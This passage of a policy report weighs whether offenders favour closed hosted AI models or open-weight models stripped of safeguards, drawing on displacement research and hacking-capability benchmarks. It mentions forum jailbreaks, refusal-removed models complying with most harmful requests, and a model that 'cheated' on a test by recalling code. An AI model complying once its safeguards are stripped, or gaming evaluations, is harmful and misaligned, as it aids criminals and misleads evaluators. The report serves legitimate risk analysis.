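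Researchers whom Broekaert and Clarke cite still regard Islamic State's drone programme as innovative. Without a state sponsor, the group used drones as flying artillery, combined them with car bombs and shelling, and made them central to its propaganda. But the innovation lay in how the group used and altered the drones. Manufacturers had already solved the hard problem of making a cheap aircraft that a beginner could fly, whereas Aum Shinrikyo had to work out every step of weapons production itself.

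Both cases suggest that groups do best with a mature product that needs little specialist knowledge. They don't show whether groups would do better with a hosted AI service or a downloaded model. Like dynamite and the parking timer, a drone belongs to its buyer, who can take it apart and use it in private. A downloaded model is more like the drone in that respect, but a hosted one is easier to start using.

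### Cybercrime as service work

Criminals online have gone further than terrorists in buying what they need. Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, interviewed people who ran "booter" services, which knock websites offline for a fee, and studied posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They describe a market in which a very small number of skilled people find ways to exploit software flaws, and a slightly larger group packages and sells these as tools. Many more people use the tools without understanding them, and a still larger group with hardly any technical skill buys services, resells products or runs scams.

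Buyers of ready-made criminal tools used to have to find an honest seller in communities full of fraudsters, often pay a high price, get the tool working, and then turn the results into money. Suppliers found they could earn more by running the tools themselves and renting out access. When the source code of Zeus, a well-known piece of criminal software, leaked, selling copies stopped being profitable and "Zeus-as-a-service" replaced them. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, young people who would once have had to learn how to attack a website can now pay someone else a small amount to do it, which has brought the skill barrier close to zero.

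Collier and colleagues found that much of the work of running cybercrime services is maintaining servers, fixing bugs and answering customers, and that it bores people so much that they burn out and close their services. News reports give a different impression, partly because of incentives to present ordinary incidents as sophisticated. *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) examines these incentives.

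Running one's own AI model creates more tedious work, which a hosting company does for a subscription fee. Criminals who already pay others to run their servers and attack tools have little reason to run AI models themselves.

However, this argument favours hosted models in general, not just closed ones. Customers of a criminal service built on a model with its safeguards removed would avoid both refusals and set-up, but they would have to trust the supplier.

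Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied how members of criminal forums use AI. They collected 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, read more than 3,000 closely, and later added material up to July 2026. Members mostly adopted mainstream products. Coding assistants mainly saved time for people who could already program, while beginners got more from the ready-made scripts that forums had always supplied. Members also shared ways to get round the safeguards on offline open-weight models, but those models were generally much weaker and slower, and needed a lot of computing power.

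In January 2026, forum members began using Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale, at the same time as the legitimate software industry. They used it mostly for general programming in support of illegal businesses. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, so their findings may not hold for invitation-only groups or for larger and more professional gangs. Members with a private model that worked well would also have some reason to keep quiet about it, though the researchers argue that guides and services for sale would normally have appeared by now if anyone had one.

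### How extremists have taken up AI

Terrorists and violent extremists seem to have been slower than criminals to adopt AI. Wells (2025) called their adoption ad hoc and experimental in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*. Supporters of Islamic State's Afghan branch attracted attention in 2024 with news bulletins read by AI-generated presenters, but the format did not become routine. A study of British far-right groups and personalities found AI-generated content in only about 2% of their posts on X between January and May 2025.

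Wells suggests that extremists may have made limited use of AI because it has so far offered them little that they couldn't already do, and because many are content with their existing methods. Wells found most other explanations unconvincing. A lack of skill or money can't explain much, because many AI tools are free and easy to use. Content moderation is also an unlikely cause, since it has not kept other terrorist material off the internet. Old and hierarchical organisations may be slow to see the possibilities, but some such crime groups have adopted AI successfully.

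He expected terrorists' use of AI to grow as the general public's did. Terrorists were slow to adopt cryptocurrency partly because so few people used it. Chatbots already have hundreds of millions of users, many of them young. On this account, extremists start using AI in everyday life and then use it for their plans, so the first model they turn to is very likely to be a popular hosted one.

Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar conclusion about Islamic State, whose supporters usually try a technology before the organisation endorses it. Supporters began making propaganda images with AI around 2023, well before any official guidance. They experimented with whatever models were available, without a central office choosing for them. By April 2026, however, some were recommending local models to each other because nobody could report their questions to the police.

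Ideology affects the choice for some movements more than for others. Salafi-jihadist groups may reject a civilisation but regard its material products as neutral, according to ICSR's *Understanding Salafi‑Jihadist Attitudes Towards Innovation* (2021). An American chatbot is therefore not forbidden simply because Americans made it, although Islamic State supporters have argued about AI-generated presenters. Racist and far-right extremists tend to distrust technology companies and prefer tools they can develop independently. *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat* (Wells, 2024) cites research on the British far right in which most discussion of AI consisted of complaints about "woke" language models. Such extremists have a reason to prefer open-weight models even if they have nothing to hide.

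The May 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center concludes that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. It found little evidence that AI has significantly improved their ability to carry out attacks, and noted that some may avoid it for fear of surveillance. CSIS expects terrorists to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms rather than on advanced systems they build themselves. This forecast covers both ChatGPT and models downloaded from Hugging Face, where CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models in May 2026.

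### The case for the stripped model

Adam Hadley, founder of the UN-backed initiative Tech Against Terrorism, agrees that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Writing later in 2026 for the same Combating Terrorism Center, he drew a conclusion from this that the argument's supporters did not intend. In his view, a leading open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards and running on private hardware, has all the traits they list, and no one monitors its use. He called it "close to an ideal terrorist technology".

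Hadley worries more about individuals who radicalise alone, often online, than about organisations. He argues that a model could help such a person without giving a single decisive piece of information, because many small contributions could add up over a long conversation. The model could correct mistakes, settle doubts and treat the person's plan as worth pursuing.

#### Cost and hardware

An extremist would need considerable resources to run the kind of model that Hadley describes, which is both private and among the leading models. The open-weight model Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, they would take up about 1,400 gigabytes, roughly the memory of 44 top gaming cards. Hadley accepts that this is beyond an individual at home, but he calls it a problem of logistics that someone with enough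 money could solve for others. Models that fit on an ordinary laptop are cheap and private but far from the frontier. On cost alone, a free or low-priced closed model is the easiest way to get high capability.

#### Set-up skill

Because stripped models are available ready-made, users only have to install them. Free programs such as Ollama handle most of the installation, and afterwards the user types questions as with any chatbot. Setup still takes effort, but mostly only once. That effort matters most to a person acting alone and in a hurry, who would have to learn unfamiliar terms and choose between thousands of files. In an organisation, one competent member can set up a model for everyone else, much as Islamic State's drone pilots did not each have to find their own supplier. Hadley's argument is therefore stronger for organisations than for the lone individuals who concern him most.

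#### Reliability

A reliable model gives correct answers and is available when needed. Closed models usually give correct answers more often. Hadley acknowledges that removing refusals can damage a model's performance, and the effect on the largest models is uncertain. Two models with their refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests in his organisation's benchmark, but a model that complies can still give wrong answers. Groups that lose people and money when a device fails have good reason to care about accuracy. It may matter less to them for propaganda or crude attacks, where rough results are good enough.

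Local models are more dependable in one respect, because no provider can interrupt the work. According to Hughes and colleagues, forum members complained from late 2024 that methods for bypassing closed models' safeguards usually lasted a week at most. A downloaded model stays the same and works offline. Offline use could matter in Chad, where only 13% of people used the internet in 2025, though a group there would still need a suitable computer and electricity.

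#### Concealment

Hadley's case is strongest here, but only for users who worry about providers. The Combating Terrorism Center's affordance article describes language models as often undetectable and safe to use, "or perceived to be so". A popular chatbot also attracts no suspicion on a phone or bank statement, because so many people have one. Running a model locally can still leave evidence, since the program may store conversations on the user's computer, where police can find them after an arrest.

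#### Adaptability and range

A group could change an open-weight model far more than a closed one, for example by training it on its own doctrine or building it into other software, but few groups have shown that they need this. In 2024 Wells judged that most terrorists lacked the computing power and skills to build a full "terrorist GPT" for radicalising and recruiting people. Ready-made models stripped of their safeguards have since removed much of that difficulty, but they have not created demand for such a tool. For everyday purposes, a commercial app that combines text, images, voice and web search is more versatile than a small local model that handles only text.

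#### Trust

Hadley's list of advantages leaves out the problem of trusting an unknown download. Stripped models often come from pseudonymous accounts, and a user with little expertise can't easily tell whether the stripping damaged a model or someone altered it to give false answers. Police or a hostile intelligence service could in principle publish an altered model. A user can reduce the risk by choosing a popular model, testing it on questions with known answers and keeping the computer offline, but this takes effort and some knowledge.

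Users of a well-known closed model can trust the product but not the company, which may report a plot to the police. Nobody monitors a model stripped of its safeguards and run on an offline computer, but the model may be faulty. A criminal service can have both a faulty product and an untrustworthy operator. Resellers of closed models are no safer. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in obvious scams on the forums in 2026, generally involving fake offers of access to Claude.

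### What the criteria can settle

Hadley is right that the usual criteria don't automatically favour closed models. His opponents have better evidence about how malicious actors have behaved so far, which has mostly involved familiar products. But a list of traits without weights doesn't show how much concealment matters compared with saving an hour of set-up or getting a more accurate answer, and that depends on the user. A teenager who already talks to a chatbot every day will probably keep using it. An organisation with patience, a technician and a serious fear of surveillance has much more reason to run its own model.

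Offenders could shift toward models stripped of their safeguards, without any change in what they want, if someone made a capable one as easy to use as an ordinary app. Hadley warns that a stripped frontier model could be hosted in a permissive country and open to anyone with an account. This would solve both the hardware and set-up problems, as rented attack services did for cybercrime. But customers would lose the privacy that made a local model attractive.

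| Adoption factor | Option it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Closed model | Many people already use one every day |
| Cost and hardware | Closed model; a small local model for someone with a suitable laptop | The largest open-weight models need very expensive equipment |
| Set-up skill | Hosted use of any model | The host does the installation and maintenance |
| Correct answers | Closed model | Small models are weaker, and stripping can do further damage |
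| Uninterrupted access | Local use | No provider can close the account or change the model |
| Willingness to help | Stripped model | It no longer refuses harmful requests |
| Hiding requests from a provider | Local use | Requests stay on the user's own machine |
| Looking like an ordinary user | Closed model | Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots |
| Adaptability | Open-weight model | Users can retrain it and build it into other software |
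| Range of functions | Closed model | One app can handle text, images, voice and search |
| Trust in the product | Closed model | A stripped model may come from an unknown source |
| Ideology | Open-weight model for much of the far right; neither for most jihadists | Far-right extremists tend to distrust technology companies |
| Poor internet access | Local use | A downloaded model works offline |
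| A skilled member and plenty of time | Local use | One person can set up a model for the whole group |
| Routine, repeated crime | Hosted use of any model | Criminals are used to renting services that others maintain |

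## What offenders did when a tool they relied on was watched or shut

An AI company that bans a user rarely learns where that person goes next. Researchers know more about what offenders did after police or companies interfered with other tools, such as encrypted phones and online drug markets. None of these tools works quite like an AI model, but the cases give a rough idea of how many blocked users are likely to move, how quickly, and what they lose by moving.

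### What research on displacement has found

Most research on displacement concerns ordinary crime in particular places. In 2009 the criminologists Guerette and Bowers reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as better locks and lighting to make offences harder or riskier. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, they started with more than 200 evaluations, of which 102 allowed some check on whether crime had moved. Those 102 contained 574 separate checks. Two reviewers independently judged whether each check was consistent with displacement or with its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among targets that the measure did not cover.

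Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion of benefits in 27%. In the thirteen studies with enough data to compare the two, any crime that moved nearby tended to be less than the crime the measure prevented, so the measure was still worthwhile.

The 26% figure is the share of checks that found signs of displacement. In any one of those checks, a handful of offenders may have moved or nearly all of them, so using 26% as the displacement rate in the earlier formula would be a mistake.

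Later reviews used better statistical methods and reached similar conclusions. In 2011 Bowers and colleagues combined results from 16 evaluations of police operations in particular areas and found that diffusion was at least as likely as displacement. Johnson and colleagues found the same in a 2012 update on situational prevention. But these reviews mostly examined whether crime had moved to nearby streets. A banned AI user who tries another model is changing tools. Criminologists call this tactical displacement and have studied it much less. Many evaluations also had short follow-up periods and could have missed a slow change.

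Offenders often give up when they are blocked, because finding another opportunity takes effort and involves unfamiliar risks. In a 1984 study by Bennett and Wright, only 43% of the burglars interviewed said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Some treated the setback as bad luck and stopped for the day. This reasoning applies well to someone who would have to learn to run a model at home, but poorly to someone who can just open a rival chatbot.

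Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* attributed diffusion partly to offenders not knowing how far an added risk extends. An AI user who loses one account might similarly assume that every chatbot reports to the police, and avoid even services that keep no logs.

### Bitcoin and Monero

Bitcoin's ledger is public, so investigators can follow money from one address to another. Monero, another cryptocurrency, hides the sender, the recipient and the amount. Criminals have had this alternative for years and still use bitcoin, so they must care about more than privacy.

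Ransomware gangs often ask for Monero and may offer a discount for using it, but victims still pay the overwhelming majority of ransoms in bitcoin, according to TRM Labs' *Monero in 2025*. The company, which traces cryptocurrency for investigators, attributes this to bitcoin being easier to buy and sell in large amounts. Binance, Coinbase, Kraken and other large exchanges have dropped or restricted Monero, and some reports counted 73 exchanges delisting it in 2025. Its price was also about two and a half times as volatile as bitcoin's over the month that TRM Labs examined. Habit may matter too, because a gang that knows how to cash out bitcoin would have to find new buyers and middlemen for Monero, but these figures can't separate the effect of habit from that of easier trading.

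Criminals eventually moved away from bitcoin, but mostly to stablecoins, which are easier for a company to control. Stablecoins are tokens whose value is tied to an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (Chainalysis, 2025) found that they made up 63% of illicit transaction volume in 2024. *Illicit Crypto Hits All-Time High $154B; Stablecoins Lead at 84%* (Kim, 2026) reported that their share rose to 84% in 2025, whereas bitcoin had accounted for about 70% in 2020. Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, and one issuer, Tether, has frozen addresses linked to scams and terrorist financing. Many users evidently accept that risk in return for a steady value and easy access to dollars.

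These percentages reflect large flows of money more than the behavior of typical criminals. Russia's A7A5 token alone moved $93 billion in 2025, so sanctions evasion has a large effect on the total. Chainalysis also left Monero out of its 2025 analysis, which makes the traceable currencies look more dominant than they are.

Drug sellers on the dark web, the part of the internet reached through anonymising software such as Tor, have shown more interest in privacy. TRM Labs' *Illicit drug sales grew and expanded outside of darknet marketplaces in 2024* reports that just over a third of the dark-web markets that opened in 2023 accepted only Monero. The share was nearly half in 2024, and TRM Labs put it at 48% in 2025. Eric Jardine, a researcher at Chainalysis, described the opposite trend in an interview that ForkLog reported in March 2025. He said that Western markets had used Monero heavily,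 but that activity fell sharply after exchanges dropped it, while bitcoin use recovered. Both accounts could be right, because a count of new markets gives small and large ones equal weight.

Like bitcoin, a closed AI model is easier to use and easier to monitor than its private alternative. The bitcoin case supports the view that many profit-driven offenders will accept some surveillance for convenience. But much of bitcoin's convenience depends on other people. A ransomware gang needs victims who can buy the currency and exchanges that will accept it, while someone using an AI model doesn't need anyone else to use the same one. Exchanges could also make Monero less useful by refusing to trade it, but nobody can make a downloaded model less capable. If an open-weight model were as good as a closed one, AI users would probably be more willing to choose it for privacy than ransomware gangs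 have been to choose Monero.

Mixers, which pool payments from many people to hide where the money came from, used to handle 10% to 15% of the ransomware money laundered each quarter. According to Chainalysis, their use fell substantially in 2024 after sanctions and police action against several of them. Gangs turned to bridges, which move funds between different cryptocurrencies, but they also held unusually large sums in personal wallets. Chainalysis attributed the holding mainly to uncertainty about where the money would be safe.

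### Encrypted phones

Some criminals pay a great deal for secrecy. EncroChat sold modified phones for encrypted messaging at about €1,000 each, plus €1,500 for a six-month subscription, according to Security Affairs' *EncroChat dismantling led to 6,558 arrests*. The first year therefore cost a customer about €4,000. The network had around 60,000 users, and SC Media reported that most were members of organised crime groups, followed by people involved in drug trafficking. These users had far more to lose from surveillance than a scammer who risks only an account.

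French and Dutch investigators broke into the network in 2020. They and their partners analysed more than 115 million conversations, according to Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders. Three years later, police had arrested 6,558 suspects, and courts had imposed a total of 7,134 years in prison, according to figures published by the security company Malwarebytes.

Many EncroChat customers switched to Sky ECC, a very similar product. SC Media said most users moved there, while Security Affairs said only that many criminals did, and neither gave a count. Sky ECC had 170,000 users, according to Commsrisk's *Police Fight a Losing Battle Against Encrypted Comms*. By March 2021 police had compromised Sky ECC too. They first stored its encrypted messages and then found a way to read them, much as they had with EncroChat, according to Computer Weekly's *Police crack world's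 largest cryptophone network*. The FBI and the Australian Federal Police also ran their own supposedly secure messaging service, ANOM.

Commsrisk argued that closing one network after another may only push criminals to the next one. That criticism is fair for messaging, but Commsrisk overlooked how much police learned while the networks were running. Customers who fled EncroChat for Sky ECC lost a supplier they trusted and then exposed themselves to police again.

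A paid criminal AI service has the same weakness as these phones. If it attracts many serious offenders, it becomes an obvious target for the police, who could also set up such a service themselves. A model running on an offline computer has no central server for police to infiltrate. Traffickers also needed a shared network to talk to suppliers and couriers, whereas one person can use a local model alone. The phone cases suggest that offenders with a lot to lose will pay for privacy, and give little reason to think that police could read what those offenders ask a local model.

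### Islamic State on Telegram

Islamic State supporters came to rely on Telegram's large public channels because Twitter and Facebook had become stricter and faster at removing their material, according to GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology. Telegram deleted some of their channels after the 2015 Paris attacks but did not keep up the effort.

Europol, the EU's police agency, organised two operations against jihadist networks on Telegram, in October 2018 and November 2019. *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*, a study from the British security research centre CREST, compared their effects using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 channels and groups. The 2018 operation had only a modest effect, although jihadists shared more links to other platforms afterwards. The 2019 operation caused a large drop in the number of posts and people posting, which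 had not reversed by the end of the study.

Supporters tried hard to rebuild on Telegram itself:

| | After October 2018 | After November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| New channels | 12 | 105 |
| Average life of a new channel | 302 days | 14 days |
| Average posts per day in each | 4.6 | 56.8 |

Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1,400 posts over the life of a typical channel created after the first operation and 800 for one created after the second. Supporters could still publish a lot, but their followers had to find a new channel about every two weeks. Hundreds of channels linked to the Nashir News Agency, which distributed official propaganda, had still not recovered when the Combating Terrorism Center published an interview with a Europol official about the operation. BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine* reported that Islamic State still released a handful of statements,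 but with much less visibility and reach.

Supporters also tried Twitter, Rocket.Chat, TamTam, nandbox and Hoop Messenger. The dataset covered Telegram, so it is better evidence of what they lost there than of how many followers they gained elsewhere.

CREST credited the second operation's success to sustained pressure, coordination between authorities and police work offline. AI companies could also apply sustained pressure. A user who loses each new account within two weeks has to keep finding new phone numbers, payment cards or resellers, whereas after a single ban they may work undisturbed for most of a year. But the propagandists mainly lost their audience, which someone asking a model for help doesn't have. A ban therefore probably hurts an AI user less than it hurt the propagandists on Telegram, except perhaps a user who had built up long conversations and files in the account.

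### Attack-for-hire websites

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after the FBI, the British National Crime Agency (NCA) and the Dutch police closed booters, which are attack-for-hire services. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then in operation, and in May 2023 it seized 13 more addresses. The researchers ran the warning page that replaced the seized sites, which let them count the people who tried to visit, and they compared four records of attacks.

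Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours and usually under almost the same name. Most of their customers did not follow, and the revived sites got 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Worldwide attacks fell by 20% to 40%, but for no more than about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may have caused only part of the fall. The second wave had no clear effect on attacks, and all 11 booters it hit returned.

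It is hard to tell from this how many individual customers moved. Vu and colleagues thought attacks might have recovered because new booters entered the market, or because customers switched to other services or methods. They found that about a quarter of the 653,107 internet addresses that reached the warning page had tried more than one seized site, which suggests that those visitors already knew of alternatives. The rest had tried only one, so many customers apparently had no alternative in mind, although an internet address does not always correspond to one person.

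Attacks had recovered in about the same time after an earlier seizure, when the FBI took the domains of 15 booter sites in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) identified 58 booter addresses under just three common top-level domains, so customers still had many alternatives.

Visitors to the seized sites were also careless about their own security. Only about 2% of visits came through public proxies or similar services, and Vu and colleagues recorded none through Tor. Many booter users wrongly believed their activity was legal, which may explain why so few hid. The scam workers who told ChatGPT what they did for a living were similarly careless.

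The police had some success with warnings as well as seizures. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people in the UK who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect faded soon after the advertisements ended. In 2022 the NCA set up fake booters that showed warnings to people who registered, partly to make customers distrust the market. Vu and colleagues later found that forum members were more likely to fear arrest than they had been five years earlier, and some booter operators gave up, including one who offered the site's source code for sale.

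A service that hosts models stripped of their safeguards for paying customers would be about as easy to close as a booter, and would probably return about as quickly. Closing it would not affect copies already downloaded. Warnings may work better for AI than they did for booters, since the provider of a closed model can show one at the moment someone makes a harmful request. But they would mainly influence casual users who had not thought about the law, and an unmonitored model would not show them.

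### Dark-web markets and ransomware groups

Dark-web markets work like ordinary shopping sites, with sellers, reviews and payments held until delivery, but most of what they sell is illegal. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used about 133 million bitcoin transactions to study 24 closures between 2013 and 2019. Police raids caused some of the closures, but in half of the 24, the operators stole customers' money.

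Total trade dropped after each market closure and recovered in nine days on average, with a median of three. Five days after a closure, 85% of the expected number of returning users were trading on another market. Returning users are people who had traded in the past week and came back on a given day, so the figure describes regular customers. About 38% of all users in the data made only one transaction, and a closure probably affects them differently.

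The people who moved were also much heavier users. They had traded a median of about $3,900, compared with $390 for those who did not move. This gives some support to the earlier worry that the most harmful users are also the most likely to move, at least if the amount traded is a fair guide to harm.

About two-thirds of the people who moved went to the same market, usually one of the largest. Drug buyers and sellers need each other, so they have good reason to gather in one place. Blocked AI users have no such need and could spread out over many models and hosts, where police would struggle more to follow them.

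Repeated closures have nonetheless weakened the markets. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* described shorter-lived markets that close before they can attract many users, and widespread mistrust among customers. In June 2025 police dismantled Archetyp, a drug market with more than 600,000 users. Abacus, which reportedly handled over 70% of bitcoin-based dark-web market sales, closed in July when its operators disappeared with customers' money, according to *Drug supply>>Dark Web* from UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. A new market, BlackOps, opened in July with 41,942 listings and had 63,979 by the end of November. UNODC estimated that dark-web markets still took in $2.5 billion in 2025.

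Police did more lasting damage to LockBit, which supplied ransomware to other criminals. American and British police disrupted it in early 2024, and the payments it received were about 79% lower in the second half of that year than in the first. Many of its operators moved to a newcomer called RansomHub, but Chainalysis found that total ransom payments still fell by 35% in 2024, to about $814 million. Some of the fall came from victims who refused to pay. An incident response specialist told Chainalysis that, unlike after earlier closures, no group had quickly taken over LockBit's market share.

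LockBit depended on its reputation among criminals and tried to protect it by listing old or invented victims. A model's developer has no comparable reputation among offenders for police to damage. Someone who hears that a particular model stripped of its safeguards gives poor answers can download a different one.

### How many would move, how fast and at what loss

These cases suggest that the displacement rate for AI differs greatly between regular and occasional users, though they don't give a single figure. Regular users of a blocked tool mostly find another within days if a close equivalent exists. Occasional users seem less likely to move, and quite possibly fewer than half do. The burglary interviews suggest this, as do the many booter customers who tried only one seized site, but neither source covers what people did later.

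In most of the cases, people moved to a close substitute. EncroChat customers bought other encrypted phones, market customers went to other markets, and Islamic State supporters opened more Telegram channels. If banned ChatGPT users behaved the same way, they would first try a new account, another company's chatbot or an open-weight model on someone else's servers. They would run a model on their own computers later, if at all. Blocked users could therefore move quickly between hosted services while only a few moved to local models, and those few would probably include many of the people with most to fear from the police.

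Offenders who moved usually lost something, but a person moving to a local model would escape several of these losses:

| Past case | Main loss after moving | Would someone moving to a local model face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin to Monero | Fewer places to exchange money | No, but answers may be worse |
| EncroChat to Sky ECC | Cost of new phones, and a second exposure to police | Possibly a cost for hardware; no provider to infiltrate |
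| Telegram to new channels and platforms | Audience | No |
| One booter to another | Time spent finding a working service, and sometimes a paid subscription | Yes, in the time spent choosing and setting up a model |
| One dark-web market to another | Deposits, reviews and trusted trading partners | No |

The move to a local model could also be permanent. Police seized nine booters a second time after they returned, and found EncroChat's former customers on Sky ECC. They cannot seize or monitor an open-weight model in the same way, because every copy works independently. Only the practical drawbacks of local models would deter offenders from using them, and those drawbacks can shrink without any change in policing.

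## Tests of how capable, costly and guarded the two kinds of model are

Open-weight models are weaker than commercial ones and need expensive hardware to run privately, both of which might deter offenders. Government institutes and independent researchers have measured how much weaker these models are, what they cost to use and how readily they refuse harmful requests. Most of the capability tests concern hacking, partly because success is easy to check.

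### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's July 2026 study tested models on 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill such as finding flaws in software or attacking a website. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 typically require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models.

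AISI also ran the models through "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 sequential steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model starts with access to the network and works alone until it finishes or has used 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had never been among the best closed models at hacking.

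Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI published its weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. With so few attempts, one success is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone gave it a way in. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks are often harder to attack.

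The institutes found a much larger difference in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. They gave the models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models wrote such exploits for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

Open-weight models have improved since then. By mid-September Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which the security company Irregular tested on 13 attack scenarios drawn from real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI compared models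 on an index that combines many hacking tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best closed models in October scored 171, but cautioned that some scores rest on only a few tests.

The gap is smaller for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a broad index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

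| Estimate | What it measured | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Combined hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
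| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the variation comes from the date on which the gap was measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December only because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime. AISI compared release dates, so its figures exclude this kind of increase. Lee and Barry appear to have counted back from October. CAISI had published an assessment of GLM-5.3 by 17 September, so counting from the model's release would have shortened Lee and Barry's gap by about a month and brought it closer to AISI's figures.

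The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, and their models then score better than they would on unfamiliar problems. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. Irregular saw a related problem when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had seen much of the original code in training, and code it reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models did this too, so it inflates scores for both kinds of model.

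Easy tests can make models look closer in ability than they are, because several models can score near the maximum even when one is far better than the rest. Epoch AI gives this as a reason why early comparisons understated how far Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, led other models in writing exploits.

A gap in months also doesn't show how much the best models improved during that time. A model three months behind is nearly as good as the leaders if progress has been slow, but it may be unable to do some tasks at all if there has been a sudden advance. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, yet it failed at all 41 of the most serious exploits. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and open-weight models had not yet matched them.

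Long tasks can widen the gap because small differences in reliability compound. Suppose one model gets each step of an attack right 98% of the time, another gets it right 95% of the time, and any mistake ends the attack. Over 32 steps, the first model finishes 52% of the time (0.98³²) and the second 19% (0.95³²). The effect is less severe in practice because real models can notice mistakes and try again, but the best models are also better at recovering from failure. Kimi K3's results fit this pattern, since it got about 60% as far as the best closed models on average but finished the attack only about a sixth as often.

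Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 show the same pattern. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that it completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours, compared with 181 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. After six hours the totals were 130 and 247, so GLM-5.3 fell from 58% of Mythos 5's total to 53%. AISI is more cautious about its own long tests because it has fewer of them than short ones. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan.

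### Cheap to rent, expensive to run privately

At the developers' advertised prices, the open-weight models in AISI's study cost much less than the closed ones they matched:

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated attack of 100 million tokens | $85 (Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| The same | $85 (Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One short task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Claude Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
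| The same | $12.50 (Claude Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

The prices per attack are for one attempt, whether or not it works. About 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost as much as one with Opus, but repetition doesn't help if the model gets stuck at the same early step each time. The prices for short tasks are a fairer comparison, because both models reliably finished them. On those tasks, GLM-5.2 cost 40% as much as its closed equivalent, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 2%.

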